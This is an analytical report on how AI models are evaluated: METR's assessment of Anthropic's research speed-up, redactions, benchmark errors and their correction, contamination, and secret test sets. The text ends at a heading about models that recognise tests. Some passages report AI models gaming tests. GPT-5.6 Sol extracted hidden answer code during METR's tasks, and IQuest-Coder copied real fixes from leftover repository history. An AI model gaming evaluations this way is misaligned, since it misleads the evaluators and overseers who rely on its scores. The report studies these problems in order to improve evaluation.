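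### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the first large assessment from inside Anthropic on 5 November 2026. It estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

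METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published evidence was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
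|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Readers can argue about these figures because METR published them, but much of the other evidence isn't public. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" had been removed. METR was still free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

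That is a sensible reason if faster AI research is dangerous, but a company would want the same thing for purely commercial reasons. An outsider can't tell which motive mattered more. A right to remove "any" non-public information is broader than the narrow redactions in Anthropic's October announcement. The assessment began two months before that announcement, so it may have run partly under older terms.

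In the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed on 20 October that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. But the reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they saw far less confidential information than the team that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. An evaluator with deeper access can be better informed, but the developer can also have more to redact.

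METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Part of the dispute was about wording. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI but said without qualification that it was less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Without access to the private version, METR could not have shown that the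 public one sounded more certain than Anthropic was.

### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that the access companies have promised leads to useful results. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

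Suppose one evaluator reports that it spent three months inside a company and considers the risk low. Another reports that a named version of the model failed at a dangerous task in all 3,000 attempts, and that it asked for the training data but didn't get it. Readers learn more from the second report, even if that evaluator had much less access. They can estimate how high the model's true success rate could be, and they know the evaluator couldn't check the training data.

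Evaluators have begun to publish some of this information. Transluce plans to list what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work. In its review, METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's stated reasons for them. This gives readers a second opinion on whether the redactions were reasonable, though they still can't see the redacted material.

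In May 2026 METR published its original review of another Anthropic report alongside an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's changes, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could therefore see the original criticism and how Anthropic's response had affected the verdict.

### The DeWitt clause

Software companies restricted what outsiders could publish about their products long before AI evaluators began negotiating redactions. In 1983 David DeWitt and two colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published a benchmark comparison of database systems in which Oracle did badly. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, reportedly called DeWitt's department head and demanded that the university fire DeWitt. Oracle then added a licence term barring customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies adopted similar terms, which became known as DeWitt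 clauses.

A vendor whose contract requires its approval before benchmark results are published can approve the tests it does well in and refuse the rest, so the published results will tend to look better than its typical performance. Database vendors answer that their products are complicated, and that an outsider who sets one up badly will publish a misleading score. That can happen, but it can be dealt with without blocking publication. Amazon's cloud terms, for example, have let customers publish benchmarks if they include everything needed to repeat the test and accept that Amazon may test their products in return. Databricks, a data company, dropped its ban in 2021 and asked competitors for the same freedom.

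In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, from using a clause that barred users from publishing reviews or benchmark results without the company's consent. The court objected largely to the clause's misleading wording, so the ruling didn't settle whether a more carefully written ban would be valid.

Some AI developers have similar restrictions, as MLCommons found when it compiled its French safety results. Other terms restrict testing without mentioning benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 forbade users to bypass its "protective measures or safety mitigations", which is what someone testing a jailbreak tries to do.

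A tester with an ordinary account therefore risks losing it or, at worst, being sued. These risks can discourage research even if the company never sues anyone, since a graduate student can't easily afford a lawsuit. They also fall mostly on people without a special agreement, who often have the fewest ties to developers.

### Legal protection for testers

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith, provided the testers follow rules for reporting what they find. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

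The second promise matters because automated systems block accounts that send many dangerous requests. A researcher whose account is blocked can't finish the test, even if the developer has promised not to sue. Developers reasonably worry that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting independent bodies such as universities vet researchers in advance, which would also stop developers from admitting only the people they like.

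American law gives testers only partial protection. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. A jailbreak test may count as security research, but a test for racial bias probably doesn't. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the law against breaking digital locks. It found that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, such as the power to suspend accounts, which a copyright exemption wouldn't change.

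A developer's voluntary promise to protect good-faith evaluators is quicker to get than a new law, but the developer can withdraw it or define good faith narrowly. A law could make the protection last and override clauses that forbid publication. It would help people who test public models, but evaluators would still need an invitation to see unreleased ones unless the law also required developers to give them access.

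## Errors in benchmarks and how they are corrected

An evaluator with full access to a model and complete freedom to publish can still report a wrong score if the test contains mistakes. Many tests have errors in the answer key, questions with two reasonable readings, or grading programs that reject correct work.

### How experts write faulty questions

Experts who write benchmarks make ordinary mistakes, but they also leave things out because they know their subject too well. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that specialists are the least likely to spell out their assumptions. In one of its examples, the prompt tells a model to sort some records, but the grader accepts only one order, which the prompt doesn't specify. In another, the prompt tells the model to search a project's history with a program called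 git, which isn't installed on the test machine.

Graders can also misjudge very short answers. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a benchmark whose grader marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong when the answer key had "$5".

Other errors raise scores. *Every benchmark is broken* describes a programming benchmark by olympiad medallists who forgot to use the official test cases and instead published a set that lets some incorrect programs pass. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger competitors on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The test environment still contained each project's later history, and the model copied the real fixes from it.

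In some fields, the right answer to a benchmark question changes after publication. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, studied cybersecurity benchmarks, which rely on public databases of software flaws and attack methods. People keep updating those databases, so an answer that was right at launch can be wrong two years later.

Finding errors in a benchmark takes a lot of time. The makers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks for AI agents on a computer's command line, spent an average of three hours of human review on each task. At that rate, checking the 14,000 questions in MMLU's test set would take one person about 20 years of full-time work. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) notes that most benchmarks are rarely revised after release. Sanmi Koyejo, who worked on the paper, told Stanford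 HAI that benchmark makers mostly agree that tests need to be more reliable but are often reluctant to commit to improving them continuously.

Benchmark makers are reluctant to repair a test that models have nearly solved because they usually have more to gain from writing a new one. By September 2026, for example, GPT-6 Astra had got almost full marks on FrontierMath's Tier 4, which Epoch AI had released only the year before.

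Commercial pressure makes these problems worse. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that comparisons between models have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs, where developers choose which benchmarks to highlight and there is no referee who might question a strange result. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies and concludes that record scores often take priority over broader concerns because of commercial and competitive pressures. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) adds that the field has a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to create meaningful benchmarks.

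### What wrong answers do to a ranking

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. If another model scores 92%, it must have matched at least ten wrong answers, either by making the same mistakes as the question writers or by having seen the key in training.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and its answer key is wrong on 50 of them. Model A gets 441 of the other 450 right and model B gets 423, so B makes three times as many mistakes as A on those questions. If both models answer the 50 faulty questions correctly and lose the points, A scores 88.2% and B scores 84.6%, which makes B look only slightly worse. If B instead gives the same wrong answer as the key on 20 of the faulty questions, it scores 88.6% and ranks first.

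Something like this happened with GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on the original questions and second once the invalid ones had been dealt with. They put the share of invalid questions at about 5%. In their own experiment, however, they used labels from an earlier team that had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, which is nearly 9%. (Stanford HAI's article gives the 5% as a share of all benchmarks, but in the paper it refers to questions in GSM8K.)

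### The FrontierMath review

Expert mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before Epoch AI used it. Epoch AI also arranged second reviews of a random sample, and these found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

That estimate turned out to be far too low. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI added a notice to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page saying an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. A month later, it announced version 2 in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which addressed "small but critical errors" in 42% of the original problems. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the details.

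| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems but less than 2% of the others. Tier 4 problems are the hardest, and they were probably also harder to repair because fewer people can work out the correct answers.

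Scores rose for all models, but their ranking stayed much the same. Version 1 was therefore mostly accurate about which models were better at mathematics, but it understated how much difficult mathematics AI could do. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, had solved about half of the private problems in Tiers 1–3. If every error made a problem impossible to get right, the highest honest score would have been about 57%, and the model was already close to it. Some errors may have been less damaging, which would make the maximum higher.

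The errors also weaken the earlier check on whether OpenAI had trained on the answers. Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on held-out problems with its scores on the rest, but it used version 1 of the benchmark, and one group may have contained more faulty problems than the other.

Epoch AI handled the disclosure fairly well. It warned readers a month before the corrections were ready, kept version 1 available and said on the new version's page that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. It also tested a selection of notable models on the new version, according to a post reproduced in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Models it didn't retest have only version 1 scores, which readers can't compare with version 2 scores.

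### Auto Benchmark Audit

Wang and colleagues used AI to look for errors on a much larger scale. In their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, one AI agent downloads a benchmark's files, and another reads each task along with its answer or grader and cites evidence for every problem it reports. A problem is minor if a sufficiently expert test-taker could work around it, and major if it makes the task unsolvable.

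The team audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The benchmarks came from recent model launches and from papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The auditor found major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%.

| Field | Tasks audited | Share with a major issue |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
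| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and other media | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Information retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |

Safety benchmarks did worst. About half of their issues were in the grading, which often depends on another language model's judgment, as in AILuminate. Mathematics benchmarks did best because most answers are numbers that a simple program can check. But FrontierMath's error rate was three times the average for mathematics in this table, so an AI auditor may miss many errors when the problems are very hard.

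Human reviewers checked 56 of the major issues, fully agreeing with 73% and at least partly agreeing with 91%. If the 73% rate held for every flagged task, the share of tasks with major issues would fall from 25.7% to about 19%. But the sample came from only 12 well-known benchmarks, and the auditor also misses some faults. When the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 proposed their own repairs, Wang and colleagues counted 21 separate faults in them. The auditor had found 14 of these in full and three in part.

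Removing the flagged tasks changed the rankings and raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked version of SWE-bench, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. A rise like this doesn't prove that the tasks were faulty. If a model solves 70 of 100 tasks and an auditor removes 15, of which the model had solved four, its score rises from 70% to 78% (66 of 85), whether the removed tasks were faulty or sound but difficult.

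The evidence is better for SWE-bench Verified. Reviewers fully confirmed 23 of 25 sampled major issues. OpenAI has also stopped using the benchmark internally and named two tasks as examples of unreliable grading. The auditor had flagged both without seeing OpenAI's explanation.

The audit used Claude Opus 4.7, so one developer's model helped determine which questions count when any developer's models are tested. Claude may flag a question as ambiguous because it has misread it. Four of the paper's seven authors also work for Together AI, which sells access to models. Neither fact shows that the results are biased, but repeating the audit with another developer's model would be an easy check.

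### Finding bad questions from the pattern of answers

Truong and colleagues, at Stanford, start from the models' results, without reading the questions at all. They assume that a benchmark measures one ability, which developers already take for granted when they report a single average score. In the simplest model of such a test, a model's chance of answering correctly depends only on its ability and the question's difficulty:

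P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Under this formula, a better model has a better chance of being marked correct on every question. Suppose four models have overall scores of 90, 80, 60 and 50, and only the two weakest are marked correct on one question. The correlation between success on that question and overall score is −0.95, when it should be positive. The most likely explanation is that the answer key is wrong, and the researchers would send the question to an expert.

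The method combines this signal with two others that compare each question with the rest of the test. The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 questions. In the best case across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions inspected were clearly flawed. A language model can also review the flagged questions first and explain what seems wrong, so an expert only has to check its reasoning.

The method may flag a sound question that tests a different skill from the others, because a model can be good at algebra and bad at geometry. It also can't detect an error in the answer key if every model is marked wrong on that question, because the correlation can't be calculated when all the results are the same. That is a serious weakness for benchmarks like FrontierMath, whose makers design them so that most models fail most of the questions.

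### The same model with different scores

Even when a benchmark's questions are flawless, its scores can be misleading because testers run it in different ways. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares several of the choices testers make, and Berriche and colleagues describe a more extreme case.

| What changed | Model and benchmark | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and randomness setting | gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond | 74% to 80%, within the range of chance |
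| Surrounding software | GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points |
| Surrounding software | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| Connection to the model | MiniMax's model on tau-bench | 23 points, by MiniMax's own account |
| Hosting company | GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond | From about 80% to under 40% |
| Rule for when to stop writing | Qwen3.6 on RedSage-Bench | 85.9 points |

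GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The software around the model affects scores more on SWE-bench Verified than on GPQA Diamond, because it gives the model tools for tasks such as opening files and running programs.

Hosting companies matter for open models because many companies run their own copies and sell access to them. The figures for GLM-4.6 come from Epoch AI's chart, as described by The Decoder. Some hosts cut answers off early or rejected requests when they were busy. In this experiment, Epoch AI tried each failed request up to three times and then marked it wrong. It doesn't normally handle failed requests this way in its published results, so the gap shows how inaccurate a careless test could be.

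Epoch AI also found that hosts run new models worse than established ones. Testers who wait a few weeks after a model's launch will therefore probably get more accurate scores than those who publish on launch day, but they will probably have fewer readers.

A simple mistake in RedSage-Bench stopped Qwen3.6 before it could answer. The benchmark stops models at the first line break, but Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before its answer. When Berriche and colleagues ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with consistent settings, nine of the ten moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. A company choosing a security model from the original rankings could easily have picked the wrong one.

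### Developers' own scores against independent ones

With so many settings to choose from, a developer could pick the ones that give its model the best score. Epoch AI looked for signs of this by comparing developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond with its own scores.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
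| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Mistral hadn't published a score, so its figure comes from an outside tester that the company endorsed. Of the other seven developers, six reported a higher score than Epoch AI found, but the average gap for the seven was only 1.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. Each comparison could detect only gaps of at least about four to six points, so developers may have gained a point or two from favourable settings, but clearly not ten.

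This is reassuring for a simple multiple-choice test, where developers have few choices to make. It is weaker evidence about tests that depend on surrounding software or large amounts of computing power, such as FrontierMath, where OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3 were much further apart.

Even GPQA Diamond has had one large discrepancy between reported scores. Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, but it couldn't identify which ones because testers often don't publish their prompts.

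Independent testers also make choices that distort scores. Three older models scored between 13% and 15% in Epoch AI's runs, although guessing among four options should give 25%. The models often failed to write their answers in the required form, and Epoch AI gave those answers no points. Outsiders can see this because Epoch AI publishes the models' full answers for most of the tests it runs, whereas few launch announcements allow the same check.

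### Sound answers to the wrong question

Correcting the answer key doesn't help if the benchmark measures something other than what its name suggests. Bean and colleagues found this problem throughout the field in an Oxford-led review of 445 benchmarks. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), about half of the benchmarks were meant to test abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but defined them poorly.

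If a logic puzzle also requires the answer in a complicated format, a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong will look bad at logic. A developer whose model passes a medical exam may claim that it has a doctor's expertise. The result doesn't support that claim, even if every answer in the key is correct, because doctors do a great deal that no exam covers.

The review covers papers from 2018 to 2024, according to The Decoder's *Most LLM benchmarks are flawed, casting doubt on AI progress metrics*, so it can't show whether newer benchmarks are better. The cybersecurity audit suggests that the problem persists. In four of its eight benchmarks, more than 95% of the questions tested mainly knowledge, although security staff also have to analyse attacks. Berriche and colleagues also found that a single factor explained 95% of the variation in scores across 23 tasks, so a buyer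 learns little more from all 23 scores than from one overall score.

In a published checklist, the Oxford-led team asks benchmark makers to define what they are measuring, separate it from unrelated skills and study why models fail. Buyers and regulators can use the checklist too, but few have time to examine every benchmark themselves.

In October 2026 Epoch AI introduced Benchmark Reviews, an initiative meant to provide a consistent source of information on benchmark quality (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Its labels include "verified", "flawed" and "not enough info". The last is useful because a reviewer who has to choose between pass and fail might pass a benchmark for lack of evidence against it. But Epoch AI also builds benchmarks and sells work to developers, so it has an interest in how its own tests compare with those it reviews. Publishing the evidence behind each label would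 let others check its judgment.

### Audits that reach false conclusions

*Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) records what went wrong when its authors checked five safety benchmarks using two small models. One of these benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs, pairs a more stereotypical sentence with a less stereotypical one. The auditors' software treated the more stereotypical sentence as the correct choice, so a Mistral model's score of 0.99 looked like excellent fairness when it meant that the model had preferred the stereotype almost every time.

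They introduced another error while fixing an earlier one. For a test of whether statements were toxic, their new program looked for the two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was there, so the program gave the same default answer. The score therefore stayed the same when they changed the format or wording of the questions, and an outsider would have concluded that the test was very stable. They discovered the fault only by looking at the raw output. This is a single small study, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

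Audits can also flag sound questions as faulty. Berriche and colleagues flagged cybersecurity questions on which most models disagreed with the answer key, then used a program that searches the web to check 998 of them. It confirmed an error in 238 and found that 653 were false alarms. Deleting the flagged questions would have removed nearly three sound ones for every faulty one. Epoch AI was right to have people check the FrontierMath questions it had flagged with AI's help before it changed any scores.

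### Whether admitting errors should lower trust

The errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems are, in one respect, a fair reason to trust Epoch AI less. Epoch AI had expert reviewers and still underestimated the benchmark's error rate about eightfold, which is a reason to be more cautious when any benchmark maker offers expert review as proof of quality.

But a benchmark with no admitted errors may be one that nobody has checked thoroughly. The AI auditor found major issues in at least 13% of tasks in every field it covered. If buyers abandon makers who admit mistakes, makers will learn not to look for them. Buyers would do better to trust version 1 of FrontierMath less and version 2 more, and to ask other benchmark makers when they last did a similar review.

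How much a correction should reassure people depends on what the maker discloses. Li and colleagues list eight things to record about each error in an audit, and most also apply to benchmark corrections. The table applies the main items to FrontierMath, using Epoch AI's May notice, June newsletter and changelog.

| What readers need to know | What Epoch AI disclosed |
|---|---|
| When and how the error came to light | An AI-assisted review in 2026, followed by human review |
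| What it affected | The number of problems in each group, but no list |
| What was wrong | "Small but critical errors", with no breakdown by type |
| What the maker changed | 135 problems corrected and 12 removed |
| How scores moved | Higher across the board, with similar rankings |
| What remains unfixed | Not stated |

Epoch AI has to keep most of the problems secret, but it could number them and publish how many had a wrong answer, an ambiguous question or a faulty grader. It could also publish each model's old and new scores side by side. SPEC's note on the Intel results was more informative in one respect, because it named the affected program and explained the objection.

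Suppose a 500-question arithmetic test turns out to have 12 wrong answers in its key. A good correction notice would list the 12 questions by number, state that a reader reported the first error on 3 March and that all 12 had been there since launch, and link to the old version. It would report that model A rises from 430 correct answers to 439 and model C from 425 to 437, so A's lead shrinks from five questions to two. It would also mention that reviewers still disagree about four other questions, because those four could put C ahead.

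## Secret test questions and models that recognise tests

A reader can report a wrong answer in a benchmark's key only if the questions are public. But public questions leak into training data, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. Developers' web crawlers pick up the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. The practice questions that developers use in later training may also include some from the benchmark. Some developers add test questions on purpose to get a higher score.

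An organisation that keeps its test questions secret avoids most of this, but outsiders then have to trust that the questions are fair, that the answer key is right and that nobody has shown either to a favoured developer.

### How much contamination raises scores

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers trained one version on 15,000 clean examples, another on 1.2 million, and a third on about 10,000 clean examples plus six maths and science benchmarks, each repeated three times.

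| Training data | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math | AMC 2023 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 clean examples | 21.7% | 34.0% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| About 13,700 examples, including the benchmarks | 40.0% | 44.5% | 77.5% | 53.3% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 60.0% | 37.5% | 92.5% | 61.2% |

Contamination raised the average by 10.8 points, more than half of what the model gained from 80 times as much clean data. But the gain from contamination was uneven, and the AMC score didn't change.

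The contaminated version might also have learned some real mathematics from the benchmark questions. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, ruled this out by writing four-choice programming tasks whose answers nobody could work out, because each depended on an arbitrary link between a code and a value. Two open models scored about 25% without the links, as expected from guessing, and between 28% and 36% after training on them. Rewording the tasks left almost all of the gain, and changing their structure left about two-thirds of it on average, so a measurement body can't fix a leaked benchmark by paraphrasing it. The gain depends on details of the training, such as how often each link is repeated (64 times here), so nobody can correct a real score simply by subtracting these figures.

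Some benchmarks show no sign of the problem. *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations on the public and private halves of one benchmark and found almost the same ranking on both, with a correlation of about 0.97. The benchmark was new, so the models had probably had little chance to train on its public half. Older tests are more likely to be contaminated. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites the report on Meta's Llama 2, which found contamination in over 16% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test.

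### Leaks that secrecy doesn't stop

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five kinds of leak and argues that a secret test set blocks only one, in which the question itself reaches the training data. If a hospital writes secret questions about rare genetic diseases using published case reports, a model may have trained on the same reports and simply recall the diagnosis. A model may also already know the outcome it is asked to forecast, or have seen so many similar puzzles that it can skip the reasoning.

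A model can also find the answers during the test. METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's final result depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

The makers of a benchmark can't rule this out in advance, because it depends on the model and on what the tester lets the model access. Angulo and colleagues therefore want whoever reports a score to state which precautions they took, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. They had two outsiders examine 41 documents from AI organisations and evaluation researchers, and none addressed all five kinds of leak. The outsiders often disagreed about how to classify what they read, so the audit's other percentages are rough.

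### Compromises between secrecy and openness

Many benchmarks publish some questions and hide the rest. Dave and colleagues trace this practice to ARC, a set of puzzles from 2019. Outsiders can study AILuminate's practice prompts and judge whether they are sensible, but they can't tell whether the hidden official prompts are equally good. FrontierMath, which OpenAI paid for, has a hold-out set to catch cheating by its sponsor, but the set is too small to reveal a slight advantage.

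Other benchmarks replace their questions regularly. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which Singh cites as examples, keep adding recent material, and *MMBench-Live* does this for models that handle images. The publisher can release old questions for inspection once they no longer count. But scores from different dates are hard to compare. If model A got 70% on the March questions and model B gets 74% on the September ones, the September questions may just be easier. The tester can rerun A only if its developer still offers it.

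New questions seem to reduce the problem. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by hiding part of each question and asking the model to fill it in, which should be hard for a model that has never seen the original. All three succeeded far less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the hidden parts, perhaps because the new questions followed a pattern.

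| Arrangement | Example | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public practice set and hidden official set | AILuminate | The practice questions | The hidden questions may be worse |
| Hold-out set in a benchmark a developer bought | FrontierMath | The gap between the two scores | The buyer has most of the questions |
| Regular replacement | LiveBench | Old questions, once they are public | Scores from different dates are hard to compare |
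| Third party tests models on blind data | NIST's AITE | The method and the scores | Everyone has to trust the third party |

### NIST's blind-data programme

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. Under its published plan (NIST, 2026), one organisation supplies the data, another supplies the model, and NIST runs the test.

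A data provider submits an original dataset that nobody else can get and a useful task to perform on it. In return, it learns how the top models do on its problem without building a test. A model provider learns how its model compares with others on data that none of them can have trained on. Both take part voluntarily.

The first three tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The programme opened with results from a single model. NIST will accept only a few more tests and models in the initial phase, but it eventually wants hundreds. It will choose the initial datasets partly for how easy they are to add.

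NIST publishes a leaderboard with each model's name, the dataset, the task, the metric, the score and its uncertainty. In its *FAQs*, NIST cautions that a model may perform quite differently on new data and that a good result is not an endorsement. NIST promises to protect the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

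The arrangement is attractive because NIST sells no AI models and doesn't need developers' fees. But an organisation that supplies a dataset knows the answers, so it would have an advantage if it also submitted a model. The plan doesn't list the data provider's name among the details the leaderboard will show. NIST could easily add it, which would let readers check whether the provider had also submitted a model.

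### Private questions with a published method

Gray Swan, an AI security company, writes its own safety benchmarks and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. In early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* contained 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. On one benchmark, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

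The company publishes its methodology, an independence policy, a log of changes and a way to report errors, though outsiders can't report badly worded questions they haven't seen. Another laboratory could use the methodology to write its own questions and see whether it gets a similar ranking. That would be a useful but expensive check, and a different result wouldn't show whose questions were at fault.

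Gray Swan also gets attacks from public competitions, in which people try to break anonymous models for prizes. The competitions attract far more people than any company could hire, but thousands of contestants then know attacks that may end up in the tests.

Readers can use the change log to spot conflicts of interest. An entry from 2 December adds results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so Gray Swan apparently ranks at least one system that carries its own name. The entry also adds a credit for Meta to the benchmark on cheating by AI agents, which suggests that a developer contributed to one of the tests.

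### Showing the questions to the developer

Most of the strongest models run only on computers that their developers control or rent. To test one, an evaluator has to send it the secret questions, and the developer can keep a copy. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface that OpenAI provided, so METR's tasks passed through OpenAI's systems. The answers stay with the evaluator, but a developer could pay experts to work them out.

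Open models don't have this problem, since the tester can download and run them on its own machines. Even then, a secret question can spread indirectly. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points to data pipelines that combine many sources and developers who train new models on the output of older ones.

A contract can forbid the developer from storing the questions, reading them or training on them. The agreement should be in writing, unlike OpenAI's promise about FrontierMath. But the evaluator would struggle to detect a breach, and the developer has a legitimate reason to keep prompts about weapons, because it monitors its service for misuse. Evaluators can also buy access through ordinary accounts, as Artificial Analysis does. This hides their identity, but the developer can still easily spot several hundred exam questions in the same format.

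An evaluator could also use up its secret questions slowly. With 1,000 questions, it could send a different 100 at each launch, so the developer would never see more than a tenth of them at once. The scores would be much noisier. For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error would rise from about 1.3 percentage points to 4.

Encryption could eventually let a developer run its model on questions it can't read and return answers that only the evaluator can decode. Agent Scout (2026), a minor news site, reports that NIST is working with OpenMined, a group that specialises in computing on encrypted data. Testing a model on encrypted questions takes far more computing power than an ordinary test, so it's hard to do with a very large model. It's more practical to put the model and the questions on a secure machine run by a third party, but then the developer has to trust that party not to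 leak the model.

### When a model knows it is taking a test

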